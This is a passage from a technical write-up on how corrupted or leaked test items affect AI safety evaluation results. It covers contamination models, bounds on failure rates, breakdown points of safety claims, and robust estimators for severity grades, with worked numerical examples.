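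Choosing items selectively amounts to deleting results. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, call this subtractive contamination and describe it as selective censoring, in which each observation is kept with a probability that can depend on its value. For example, an evaluator might drop responses that the judge found hard to classify. If the 1,000 remaining items include 10 failures, and the 40 deleted items were all failures, the true rate is 50/1,040, or 4.8%, rather than the observed 1%. Deletion can distort the failure rate almost as much as replacement, even though every remaining result is correct.

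### Why no estimator can do better

No estimator, including the plain average, can recover the true failure rate from pooled pass-or-fail data, where the evaluator has only the overall counts of passes and failures.

Under replacement with an ε of 4%, two AI models with different failure rates can produce the same results on 1,000 requests. If the first model never fails but corruption turns 10 of its passes into failures, the evaluator sees 10 failures and 990 passes. The evaluator sees the same results if the second model fails on 50 requests and corruption hides 40 of those failures. An estimator uses only the data, so it must return the same number for both models. An estimate of 2.5% is wrong by 2.5 percentage points for each model, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

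Under Huber contamination, two AI models with different true failure rates can also have the same recorded rate. Suppose the contamination rate is 4%. One AI model has a true failure rate of 1%, and its corrupted items always show failures, so its recorded rate is 0.96 × 1% + 4%, or 4.96%. A second AI model has a true failure rate of 5.17%, and its corrupted items never show failures, so its recorded rate is 0.96 × 5.17%, which is also 4.96%.

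*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves the general result that any two distributions whose total variation distance is ε / (1 − ε) can produce identical data under Huber contamination. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. On a pass-or-fail test, it is the difference between the two failure rates. When ε is 4%, ε / (1 − ε) is 4.17 percentage points, which is the gap between the two AI models above.

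Adding test items does not help, because the two cases stay identical at any sample size. Blanchet and colleagues report that the best achievable error is roughly the larger of two terms. The first is the sampling error for clean data. The second, which depends on ε, is the largest distance between two answers that contamination can make indistinguishable.

Robust estimators help more when the data can take extreme values. For bell-shaped data, the median's error stays within about 1.25ε standard deviations under Huber contamination when ε is small and the sample is large. According to *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. If the adversary can also remove correct values, the figure doubles to about 2.5ε. On a pass-or-fail test, robust estimators can improve little on the plain average. When the replacement interval does not reach 0 or 1, the recorded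 rate is its midpoint, so no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

Horowitz and Manski conclude that researchers should estimate the bounds instead of looking for a single best number. They repeat the argument in the journal version of their paper, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995). They argue that without a limit on ε, nobody can say how far off a single number might be, even if it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to state an ε.

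Horowitz and Manski's approach also differs from classical robust statistics in its timing. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that in robust statistics, researchers look for a good estimator before anyone has collected the data, while Horowitz and Manski ask what a researcher can conclude afterwards. For example, before a test with 4% Huber contamination, an evaluator knows that an AI model with a true failure rate of 1% could have a recorded rate between 0.96% and 4.96%, and that one with a true rate of 5% could have a recorded rate between 4.8% and 8.8%. These ranges overlap, so the test might not distinguish the two models. Once the evaluator sees a recorded rate of 1%, however, they can rule out a true rate of 5%.

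Vallinayagam and colleagues study how many samples it takes to tell two distributions apart. They find that an adversary who can both add and remove results is, up to a constant factor in the number of samples, no worse than a Huber adversary with twice the ε. This seems to conflict with the example, where doubling ε to 8% raises the Huber upper bound only to 1.09%, far below 5%. The distinction also explains this result, because their comparison is about the worst data that could arise, and a recorded rate of 1% is far from the worst case for Huber contamination. At that rate, the Huber interval is almost entirely below the score, where it does not weaken a safety claim.

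### Rare failures

Developers most want precise claims about severe failures, such as giving working instructions for a weapon. These failures should be so rare that a test may find none.

If the recorded failure rate in the whole population of items is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit from sampling alone. Under replacement, the true rate can exceed the recorded rate by up to ε, so the upper limit becomes 3/n + ε. Under Huber contamination, the limit is (3/n) / (1 − ε).

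| Items, with no failures | No corruption | Replacement, ε = 0.05% | Replacement, ε = 4% | Huber contamination, ε = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.35% | 4.3% | 0.31% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 4.03% | 0.031% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.053% | 4.003% | 0.0031% |

Suppose a developer claims that its AI model fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000. With no corruption, a test of slightly more than 3,000 items with no failures would support the claim. Under replacement, no number of items is enough unless ε is below 0.1%, and with 10,000 items ε must be below 0.07%. Such small fractions are hard to guarantee. The three extra items that Anthropic found in its BrowseComp results changed the score by 0.24 percentage points, more than twice the 0.1% limit.

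Under Huber contamination, the same claim is easy to support. With 10,000 items and no failures, it holds as long as ε is below 70%, because more than 3,000 sound items remain and the corrupted items are no different in difficulty. Whether such a claim is supported may therefore depend entirely on whether corruption is independent of the correct outcomes.

Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme example of the same problem, a distribution in which only one value ever repeats. That value is the mean, and it appears with probability ε. With clean data, anyone can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat. An adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the data can remove every copy of that value, which erases all information about the mean. Rare failures are vulnerable in the same way, because all the evidence for them is in a tiny share of the results.

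In the sum 3/n + ε, ε is the chance that a randomly drawn item is corrupted. If the evaluator instead assumes that up to εn of the items in this test are corrupted, the upper limit is somewhat higher, because the number of hidden failures also varies by chance. With five hidden failures in 10,000 items, the 95% upper limit is about 0.105% instead of 0.08%, which is just high enough that the test no longer supports the developer's claim.

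### Are the bounds too wide to use?

An interval from 0 to 5% may seem too wide to be useful when the measured failure rate is 1%. The upper end is also unlikely, because the true rate is 5% only if corruption hid four out of every five failures and affected no other items. A developer could fairly object that its test is not that badly corrupted.

The evaluator can answer by adding assumptions. Molinari describes it as standard practice to start with what the data alone imply and then report how each assumption changes the interval. The next table does this for an ε of 4% and two recorded failure rates. In the rows where the evaluator knows which items are corrupted, the calculation assumes that those items make up exactly 4% of the test and that all recorded failures are on other items.

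| Assumption | True rate if q = 1% | True rate if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of items are corrupted | 0 to 5% | 6% to 14% |
| Corruption can only hide failures | 1% to 5% | 10% to 14% |
| Corruption is independent of the correct outcomes | 0 to 1.04% | 6.25% to 10.42% |
| Corruption is independent and can only hide failures | 1% to 1.04% | 10% to 10.42% |
| The evaluator knows which items are corrupted | 1% to 5% | 10% to 14% |
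| The evaluator knows which items are corrupted, and corruption is independent | 1.04% | 10.42% |

Assuming that corruption only hides failures rules out any true failure rate below the recorded one, but it does not lower the upper bound, so it doesn't help a developer show that a failure rate is low. The assumption can also be wrong, since the insider-trading experiment suggests that leakage may sometimes add failures.

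Assuming independence lowers the upper bound by almost four points at a recorded rate of 1%. An evaluator who cannot defend full independence can instead assume that items that would have failed are at most k times as likely to be corrupted as the average item. Corruption then hides at most a share kε of the failures, and the true rate is at most q / (1 − kε), or q + ε if that is lower. In the example, the upper bound is 1.25% for k = 5, 1.67% for k = 10, 2.5% for k = 15 and 5% for k = 20. The evaluator and the developer can then argue about k, which is more concrete than arguing about whether the bounds are too pessimistic. For instance, k is probably close to 1 if 4% of a test leaked with a random sample of web pages, but it could be near 20 if the developer trained on prompts that had defeated its previous model.

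If the evaluator knows which items are corrupted, the interval narrows to the width of their share of the test. The outcomes on those items can be treated as missing, and *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows that the interval for a probability is then exactly as wide as the missing share. With a recorded failure rate of 10% and 4% of items corrupted, the interval shrinks from eight points to four. To get a single number, the evaluator must also assume that the failure rate on the corrupted items would have been the same as on the rest.

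Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. A reader who doubts that leaks are random can use the table's first row, while one who has seen evidence that leaks are random can use the third.

Researchers in other fields use such bounds. Kurisu, Okamoto and Otsu (2026), in *Lee Bounds for Random Objects*, describe a related method as widely applied in experiments where participants drop out. It assumes that the treatment can affect dropout in only one direction. They extended the method and applied it to US time-use data, deleting responses to imitate dropout. When 90% of one group and 85% of the other remained, the bounds put the average share of time spent on leisure between 59% and 64%. When only 70% of the second group remained, the range widened to between 54% and 68%. Molinari also cites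 studies of school performance that apply Horowitz and Manski's approach to test scores that may not be valid for every student, and that use extra information from partial checks of the data.

Comparing two rates requires a wider interval than bounding one. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) applies the bounds to a choice between two treatments when the researcher knows which outcomes are unusable. The width of the interval for the difference in success rates is the sum of the two unusable shares. Suppose two AI models fail on 1% and 3% of their sound items, and 4% of the results for each are unusable. The first model's true failure rate could be anywhere from 5.9 points below the second's to 2.1 points above it, so either model could be safer.

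All these intervals also require ε to be at least as large as the real corrupted fraction. A small error in ε has a small effect on the failure-rate bounds. If the real fraction is 5% instead of 4%, the upper bound under replacement rises by one point. A yes-or-no decision can be much more sensitive to such an error. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which a test designed for a slightly smaller ε than the real one becomes no better than guessing as the sample grows. The ε to use is therefore a cautious upper limit on the corrupted fraction, not a best guess.

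## Breakdown points of estimators and of safety claims

To calculate bounds, an evaluator assumes that some fraction of the test items is corrupted and works out which true failure rates are possible. Readers of safety reports often need the reverse calculation. If a developer says that its model fails on fewer than 5% of harmful requests, they want to know what fraction of the items would have to be corrupted before the test no longer supported that claim. This fraction is the claim's breakdown point. Hampel's original breakdown point is defined for estimators and has no sensible value for a failure rate.

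### The breakdown point of an estimator

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) uses Donoho and Huber's definition of the breakdown point for finite samples. If an adversary can alter any m of the n values in a sample, an estimator's breakdown point is the smallest m/n that lets the adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far.

One extreme value can move the mean any distance, so for the mean m is 1 and the breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ / n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is about 1/2 in large samples. With five values it is 3/5, which is why it took three errors to move the median of the five severity grades in the earlier example to any value.

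The breakdown point of some estimators depends on the data. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather (2007) give an example with the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread defined as the median distance from the median. In a sample of 11 distinct numbers, the adversary must alter five to break this measure. Their sample of 11 contains the number 1.3 five times, so changing one other value to 1.3 makes more than half of the numbers identical, and the measured spread falls to zero. Statisticians count this as breakdown because they often divide by the spread. Severity grades from 1 to 10 also contain many repeated values, so an evaluator who uses this measure on grades should calculate its breakdown point for the actual data.

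This definition doesn't suit a failure rate, because the rate always stays between 0% and 100% and no m is large enough to move it arbitrarily far. Under the definition, the average of pass-or-fail results never breaks down, which would make it more robust than the median of unbounded data. Yet a test with 1,000 recorded passes is useless if all of them are false.

### The dispute over bounded scales

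Davies and Gather argue that a high breakdown point means little unless the estimator is also equivariant, that is, unless its estimate shifts or rescales along with the data. If every temperature in a sample rises by 10 degrees, equivariant estimates of the typical temperature, such as the mean and the median, also rise by 10 degrees.

If adding a constant to every value shifts an estimator by the same constant, its breakdown point can't be much above 1/2. For example, an adversary can corrupt the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 in two ways. Adding 1,000 to the first two gives a high sample of 1,001, 1,002, 2 and 3. Subtracting 1,000 from the last two gives a low sample of 1, 2, −998 and −997. The low sample is the high sample with 1,000 subtracted from every value, so the two estimates must differ by 1,000. At least one of them is therefore 500 or more away from the original estimate, even though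 each sample keeps half of the original values. The adversary can make this error as large as they like by using a number larger than 1,000.

This limit does not hold without equivariance. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 2% has a breakdown point of 1, because no corruption can move it. Davies and Gather also describe a less trivial estimator, which calculates an ordinary estimate from n values but cuts it off at −n and n. The cut-off rarely changes the estimate in a large sample of clean data, but it guarantees a breakdown point of 1. Every proof they know of that sets a limit below 1 for reasonable estimators relies on equivariance.

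On a pass-or-fail test, equivariance rules out very few estimators. Adding 5 to a pass is meaningless, and the only natural transformation is to swap passes and failures, which should turn an estimate of p into 1 − p. Even an estimator that always returns 50% has this property. Davies and Gather cite a proof by Ruckstuhl and Welsh that estimators with the property can have a breakdown point of 1.

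The journal printed the paper with replies, titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, by Tyler (2005), Oja (2005), He (2005), Genton and Lucas (2005) and others. Several respondents proposed definitions of breakdown that would also work on a bounded scale.

Tyler suggests that an estimator could count as broken when corruption can push it to the edge of its possible values. The constant estimator then has a breakdown point of 0, which fits the intuition that it contains no information about the data. For a failure rate, the edges are 0% and 100%, so under this definition a model's score looks less robust the safer the model appears. If a test records 10 failures in 1,000 items, changing those 10 results brings the rate to 0%, so the breakdown point is 1%. If it records no failures, the rate is already at the edge and the breakdown point is 0.

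One of Oja's definitions counts an estimator as broken when the set of estimates the adversary can produce no longer depends on the original data. Oja points out that the mean of non-negative numbers then has a breakdown point of 1, because a low mean still shows that the smallest original value was low. The same reasoning applies to a failure rate. Even if the adversary has altered 999 of 1,000 results, a recorded rate of 100% shows that the one unaltered item was a failure. The same average therefore has a breakdown point of 1% under Tyler's definition and 100% under this one.

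Genton and Lucas also define breakdown as a loss of information about the uncorrupted data. Their main example is a standard time-series estimator of how strongly each value depends on the one before. A single huge outlier drives the estimate to 0, the middle of its range from −1 to 1, which makes it useless even though it has not moved far.

In their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather object that robust statistics has always been about how far an estimate can move, not how much information it carries. They imagine a German law that makes insurers assume every man lives to 75. The figure carries no information about an insurer's customers, but it is close enough to the truth for insurers to stay in business. A law requiring them to assume 65 could ruin them, because that figure is much further from actual lifespans.

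Both sides have a point that applies to safety tests. The size of an error matters, as Davies and Gather say, and an error of half a percentage point may not be important. But nobody should accept an estimate that is always 2%, whatever the data, as evidence that a model is safe, even if the true rate happens to be 2%. Xuming He recommends following the spirit of the definition rather than its letter, and describes the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of contamination that could make an estimator or a test uninformative or unusable. For a classifier, that could be the fraction at which it does no better than random guessing.

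Davies and Gather also address this problem in the rejoinder by showing that a statistician can count any set of values as breakdown within their framework, but has to judge case by case whether the choice is sensible. For a developer who says that a model fails on fewer than 5% of requests, the natural choice is every failure rate of 5% or more.

### From estimators to claims

The breakdown point of a claim is the smallest corrupted fraction at which the data no longer support it. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) traces the idea back at least to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. They essentially worked out how strongly a hidden factor would have to be correlated with smoking to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer if smoking did no harm.

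Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition. Their "identification breakdown point" is the largest share of errors at which the bounds on a quantity stay short of the edges of its possible range. For a probability with recorded value q, they find that it equals the smaller of q and 1 − q, under both Huber contamination and replacement corruption. A recorded failure rate of 1% therefore has an identification breakdown point of 1%, the same as under Tyler's definition. Above that share, the evaluator can no longer rule out a true rate of zero. This matters little to a developer who wants to show that failures are rare, because the upper bound does not reach 100% until the error share ε is 99%.

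Jörg Stoye removed this limitation by pointing out that any claim about a quantity can have a breakdown point. Masten and Poirier then extended the idea to several assumptions at once. They start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that, combined with the data, still lead to it, whereas empirical researchers ordinarily start with data and assumptions and then draw a conclusion. With two assumptions, the answer is a curve, which they call a breakdown frontier. Each axis measures how far one of the assumptions may be wrong. The conclusion holds in the area below the curve, which they call the robust region.

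Their example concerns young people in Uganda, some of whom an armed group had abducted and made child soldiers. The baseline assumptions were that abduction was as good as random and did not change anyone's rank in the wage distribution. The conclusion that at least 10% of people earn more if they are not abducted holds even if both assumptions are badly wrong. The stronger conclusion that at least 25% do is more sensitive, especially to departures from random abduction. In general, a stronger claim has a smaller robust region.

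Breakdown points can also show which of two datasets better supports a claim. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) examines the claim that a treatment had a nonnegative average effect on the people who received it. The claim's breakdown point, measured as a departure from random assignment of treatment, is 0.123 in experimental data and 0.049 in observational data. Whether 0.049 is high enough depends on how large a departure is plausible, so the paper compares breakdown points with reference values from the data. An evaluator likewise needs an upper limit on ε to judge whether a breakdown point of 4% is reassuring.

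### How a claim can fail while the estimator holds

A safety claim can be fragile even when it is based on a robust estimator. The median of the five severity grades 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 has a breakdown point of 3/5. An evaluator might use these grades to claim that the median severity is at most 2. If one of the 2s should have been a 10, the true median is 3, so a single error among the five grades makes the claim false even though it shifts the median by only one grade.

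Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, address this gap by counting how many observations someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. As that amount grows without limit, their measure becomes Donoho and Huber's. They also apply it to statistical tests, using blood pressure data from 10 men who took calcium and 11 who took a placebo. One of the robust estimators they use breaks down completely only when half of the smaller group is corrupted. The original data show no significant benefit from calcium. Changing a single measurement could make the benefit significant at the 5% level, but no single change could do so at the much stricter 0.1% level.

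Their approach starts from the observed data, while an evaluator is concerned with the true data. Under replacement corruption, the number of changes needed to get from one to the other is the same in either direction. If an adversary needed 40 changes to turn the true results into the recorded ones, it also takes 40 changes to restore the true results.

Such counts describe the worst case, which has long drawn criticism. *Fragility Measures For Typical Cases* (2022) notes that Donoho and Huber themselves discussed a version with random changes. For safety claims, the choice between replacement corruption and Huber contamination raises the same issue, and the two can give very different breakdown points.

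### Breakdown points for common safety claims

The table applies the bounds from the previous section to invented results. Each claim holds while ε is below the figure shown. In the table, q is the recorded rate and c is the limit named in the claim. When two models are compared, d is the gap between their recorded failure rates, and the same bound on ε applies to both models. F is the share of responses with a recorded severity grade of 3 or lower.

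| Claim | Recorded result | Replacement corruption | Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 5% | q = 1% | c − q = 4% | 1 − q/c = 80% |
| The model completes more than 20% of dangerous tasks | q = 30% | q − c = 10% | (q − c) / (1 − c) = 12.5% |
| Model A fails less often than model B | 1% and 3%, so d = 2 points | d/2 = 1% | d = 2% |
| The same, if corruption can only hide failures | 1% and 3% | d = 2% | 1 − 1%/3% = 67% |
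| The median severity is at most 3 | F = 80% | F − 1/2 = 30% | 2F − 1 = 60% |
| The model can fail | One failure on an item known to be sound | Holds at any ε | Holds at any ε |

Suppose a safety claim says that a model's failure rate is below a limit c, and the recorded rate is q. If a fraction ε of the test items has been replaced, the true rate can be as high as q + ε, so the claim can be false once ε reaches c − q. This difference is the claim's breakdown point, and claiming a lower limit from the same data reduces it. A claim that the model never fails has a breakdown point of zero, because a single hidden failure makes it false.

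Under Huber contamination, the breakdown point depends instead on the ratio of q to c. The 80% figure means that if only 200 of the 1,000 items were sound, the claim would only just fail, because the upper bound would be 10 failures in 200 items, or exactly 5%. This assumes that whether an item is corrupted does not depend on its correct outcome, which few evaluators could defend for such a heavily corrupted test.

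The claim that a model has a dangerous capability, based on a high success rate, has a breakdown point of 12.5% if corruption is random and 10% if it is not. These are close because the model could not complete most of the tasks, so even random corruption can create many false successes. When failures are rare, by contrast, random corruption hides few of them. Arguing that corruption was random therefore does little to support a claim that a model is dangerous, but it may do a great deal to support a claim that it is safe.

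When model A looks safer than model B, corruption may have both hidden A's failures and added failures to B's score, so each percentage point of corruption can account for two points of the gap. If the recorded failure rates are 1% for A and 3% for B, corruption of 1% of the items is enough for both true rates to be 2%. If corruption can only hide failures, B's true rate is at least 3%, and closing the gap takes corruption of 2% of the items. Comparisons between good models are much more fragile than claims about either model alone. In the table, the claim that A's failure rate is below 5% tolerates four times as much replacement corruption as the claim that A is safer than B.

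A claim that the median severity grade is at most 3 holds as long as more than half of the true grades are 3 or lower. If 80% of the recorded grades are 3 or lower, the claim can be false only if corruption lowered at least 30% of all grades. The claim is robust but weak, because the median doesn't reflect how dangerous the worst answers are.

In Horowitz and Manski's income data, the official statistics put 59.1% of US households below $35,000 and 65.7% below $40,000. Under replacement corruption, the breakdown point is 9.1% for the claim that the median was at most $35,000 and 15.7% for the claim that it was at most $40,000. Up to 12.1% of households had not given full answers, so the data support only the $40,000 claim. If non-response was unrelated to income, the breakdown point of the $35,000 claim doubles to 18.2%, and the data support it too. Horowitz and Manski's own bounds agree,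 putting the median at no more than $37,273 in general and no more than $33,026 under that assumption.

One failure on an item known to be sound is enough to show that a model can fail. If an evaluator reads the full transcript and confirms that the response is dangerous and the prompt was fair, the claim holds even if every other item is corrupted. Without that check, the claim depends on the corrupted fraction ε. If a test records 10 unexamined failures in 1,000 items, all 10 could be false once ε reaches 1%.

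Developers often make several claims together, and Masten and Poirier show that a joint conclusion holds only where each of its parts does. Suppose a developer claims that its model fails on fewer than 5% of harmful requests and refuses fewer than 1% of harmless ones, and the recorded rates are 1% and 0.6%. Under replacement corruption, the breakdown point is 4% for the failure claim and 0.4% for the refusal claim. If the same limit on ε applies to both tests, the joint claim has a breakdown point of 0.4%.

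### A breakdown frontier for a failure rate

The breakdown points of 4% and 80% for a low failure rate are two ends of a frontier. The points in between depend on k from the previous section, the most by which items that would have failed are over-represented among the corrupted ones. The claim that the failure rate is below c holds while ε is below

(1 − q/c) / k or c − q, whichever is larger.

The next table gives points on two such frontiers for a recorded failure rate of 1%.

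| k | "Below 5%" holds while ε is below | "Below 2%" holds while ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4% | 1% |

A reader who thinks that up to 6% of the items leaked, and that prompts which defeat models are up to ten times as likely to leak, can accept "below 5%" but not "below 2%". If the reader thought the factor could be 20, they could accept neither claim. The frontier shows people who disagree about k and ε whether their disagreement affects the conclusion.

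*Robustness to Missing Data* (Ober-Reynolds, 2024) gives a similar example for data that are missing instead of false. Researchers observe 70% of a population, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and want to show that the overall mean is above 0.4. If every missing value were 0, the mean would be only 0.35, so the worst-case bounds do not support the claim. But the claim is false only if the missing values average about 0.17 or less, compared with 0.5 for the observed ones. Ober-Reynolds measures the difference between observed and missing cases on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how well the values would predict which cases are missing. On this scale, the breakdown point is slightly above 0.2. A reader who finds a difference that large implausible can accept the claim despite the worst-case bounds.

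### The effect of sampling error

The breakdown points above treat the recorded rates as exact. A test with finitely many items only estimates each rate, so the breakdown point is also an estimate. Masten and Poirier credit Patrick Kline and Andres Santos with first explicitly proposing, in 2013, to account for this uncertainty. Ober-Reynolds recommends that researchers publish a lower confidence limit next to the estimated breakdown point, so that readers can see how much robustness the data establish. Ke and Avella Medina obtain intervals for their breakdown point by repeatedly reweighting the observations at random and recalculating it.

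For pass-or-fail items, an evaluator can get a lower limit on the breakdown point by replacing the recorded rate with the less favourable end of its confidence interval. With 10 failures in 1,000 items, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, so the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.62%. The breakdown point of the claim "below 5%" then falls from 4% to about 3.4% (5% − 1.62%) under replacement corruption, and from 80% to 68% under Huber contamination. The table repeats the calculation for the other claims under replacement corruption. For the comparison, each model gets a separate set of items.

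| Claim | No sampling error | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 5% | 4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| The model completes more than 20% of dangerous tasks | 10% | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| Model A fails less often than model B | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| The median severity is at most 3 | 30% | 27.5% | 29.2% |

Sampling error reduces the comparison's tolerance for corrupted items the most, because both scores have sampling error and the gap between them is small. With 1,000 items per model, the comparison tolerates only about four corrupted items in each test. Sampling error doesn't weaken the claim that a model can fail, since a single confirmed failure proves it regardless of how often failures occur.

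The upper bound from Miller's formula is somewhat too low when there are few failures. An exact binomial interval for 10 failures in 1,000 items extends to 1.83%, which lowers the breakdown point of the claim "below 5%" to about 3.2%. This difference matters more when the claimed limit is closer to the recorded failure rate.

In a small test, sampling error can exceed the gap between the measured success rate and the threshold in a claim. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, a success rate of 30%, and an evaluator concludes that it can complete more than 20% of such tasks. Without sampling error, the breakdown point would be 10%, or four tasks. But the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 44%, so the test does not support the conclusion even if every item is sound. With more tasks and the same success rate, the breakdown point could approach 10% but not exceed it.

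## Robust estimators for graded scores and grouped items

Robust estimators usually lose some precision on clean data, and they differ in how well they protect against corrupted data. Suppose ten responses deserve the severity grades 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 2, 3, 4 and 3, on a scale from 1 to 10, but the judge misreads the fourth and eighth responses and gives each a 10. The mean rises from 3 to 4.5.

Deleting suspicious grades before averaging the rest can leave false grades in the data. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, warns that several outliers can mask each other. Suppose the rule is to delete any grade more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the judge had misread only the fourth response, its 10 would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule would delete it. With two false 10s, the standard deviation grows to 3.1 and each 10 is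 only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so both stay.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The recorded grades in order are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 10 and 10. With ten grades, the median is the average of the middle two, 3.5. On clean, normally distributed data, the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so an evaluator needs 57% more responses to get the same precision from the median.

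Below its breakdown point of about 1/2, the median can still be wrong by a limited amount. Under Huber contamination of normal data, the worst case puts all the false values on one side. The median then moves b standard deviations, where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2 and Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b. The largest bias is therefore

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

This is about 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10% and 0.97 at 40%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 50%.

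*Short course on robust statistics* confirms that no estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) treats robust estimation as solved for a single normally distributed score. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, show that contamination starts to outweigh sampling error once the corrupted fraction ε exceeds about 1/√n, where n is the number of scores. With 10,000 scores, this happens at roughly 100 corrupted scores.

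The trimmed mean drops a fraction α of the values from each end and averages the rest. With α = 20%, the evaluator drops the scores 1, 2, 10 and 10, and the result is 3.67. With α = 10%, one false 10 remains and the result is 4.25. The breakdown point is α, so α has to be at least as large as the fraction of scores that could be corrupted at one end. On clean normal data, trimming 20% from each end raises the estimate's variance by 14%, and trimming 10% raises it by 6%.

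*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a variant for reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards. The algorithm uses half of the data to set a lower and an upper cut-off. In the other half, it moves any value outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, then averages the results. If the uncorrupted values are known to lie in a fixed interval, using its ends as the cut-offs gives a better guarantee. On a scale from 1 to 10, however, cut-offs of 1 and 10 change no grades, so the estimator is a plain average.

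### Huber's M-estimator

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the value θ that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − θ) over all the grades xᵢ, where

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ h, and h|u| − h²/2 otherwise.

Equivalently, θ solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, where ψ(u) is u clipped to [−h, h]. Each grade's effect on the estimate is proportional to its distance from θ, up to a maximum of h. A large h gives the mean and a very small one gives the median.

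With h = 1, the recorded grades give θ = 3.6, where the upward and downward pulls cancel. The three 3s pull the estimate down by 0.6 each, and the 1 and the 2 pull it down by 1 each. The two 4s pull it up by 0.4 each, and the 5 and the two 10s pull it up by 1 each, so a false 10 has no more influence than the genuine 5.

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that M-estimators have a breakdown point of 1/2 when ρ is symmetric and ψ is bounded and never decreases. Some variants let ψ return to zero, so that very distant values have no influence. If ρ is also bounded, their breakdown point is typically slightly below 1/2.

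If h equals one standard deviation, the variance on clean normal data is about 11% higher than the mean's. The best h depends on ε. In units of the standard deviation, the choice that minimises the largest possible variance solves

2φ(h)/h − 2Φ(−h) = ε / (1 − ε),

where φ is the standard normal density. This gives h = 1.14 for ε = 10% and 0.86 for ε = 20%. The result assumes symmetric contamination, which two false 10s are not.

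Ke and Avella Medina give an exact formula for how far a given number of changes can move such an estimator. The largest upward shift comes from replacing the smallest values with infinitely large ones. Starting from the ten true grades, two changes can move Huber's estimate by at most 0.67, so the judge's two errors, which moved it by 0.6, were close to the worst case. Two changes can move the mean by as much as 1.7. Three changes can move Huber's estimate by a whole grade.

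### Hodges–Lehmann and median of means

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator is the median of the averages of all pairs of values, including each value paired with itself. The ten grades form 55 pairs, and the median of their averages is 4. The false grades affect this estimator more than the ordinary median because they make up 20% of the grades but appear in 19 of the 55 pairs, or 35%. The estimator breaks down once half of the pairs contain a corrupted value, which in large samples happens at a corrupted fraction of 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. Its advantage is its precision on clean normal data, where its variance is only 5% higher than the mean's.

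Median of means splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Pairing the grades in their original order gives averages of 2, 7, 4, 6 and 3.5, so the estimate is 4. One bad value can spoil a group's average, so the breakdown point is about 1/(2b) for groups of b values. On normal data with many groups, median of means is about as imprecise as the median.

Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) explain in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* why people use median of means. When data have a finite variance but frequent extreme values, median of means and the trimmed mean can achieve error limits similar to those for normal data, while the plain average cannot. Grades from 1 to 10 have no such extremes, so splitting them into random groups has little benefit.

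The table compares the estimators. The fourth column shows how many of the ten grades an adversary would have to falsify to move the estimate without limit, if the scale had no upper end.

| Estimator | True grades | Recorded grades | False grades to break it | Breakdown point, large samples | Extra variance, clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Median | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 50% | 57% |
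| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 20% | 14% |
| Huber, h = 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 | 50% | 11% |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 3 | 4 | 4 | 29% | 5% |
| Median of means, groups of two | 3 | 4 | 3 | 25% | 57% |

### Extreme outcomes may be real

All the robust estimators in the table limit the influence of unusual values, but in a safety test those values may be the failures the evaluator is looking for. If a model fails on 3% of harmful requests and the evaluator trims 5% of the results from each end, this removes every failure and the reported failure rate is zero. The same happens for any failure rate up to 5%.

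The other estimators also understate rare failures on pass-or-fail items. Like the median, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator ignores them, giving zero for any failure rate below about 29%. Huber's estimator with h = 0.1 gives 0.3% when the failure rate is 3%.

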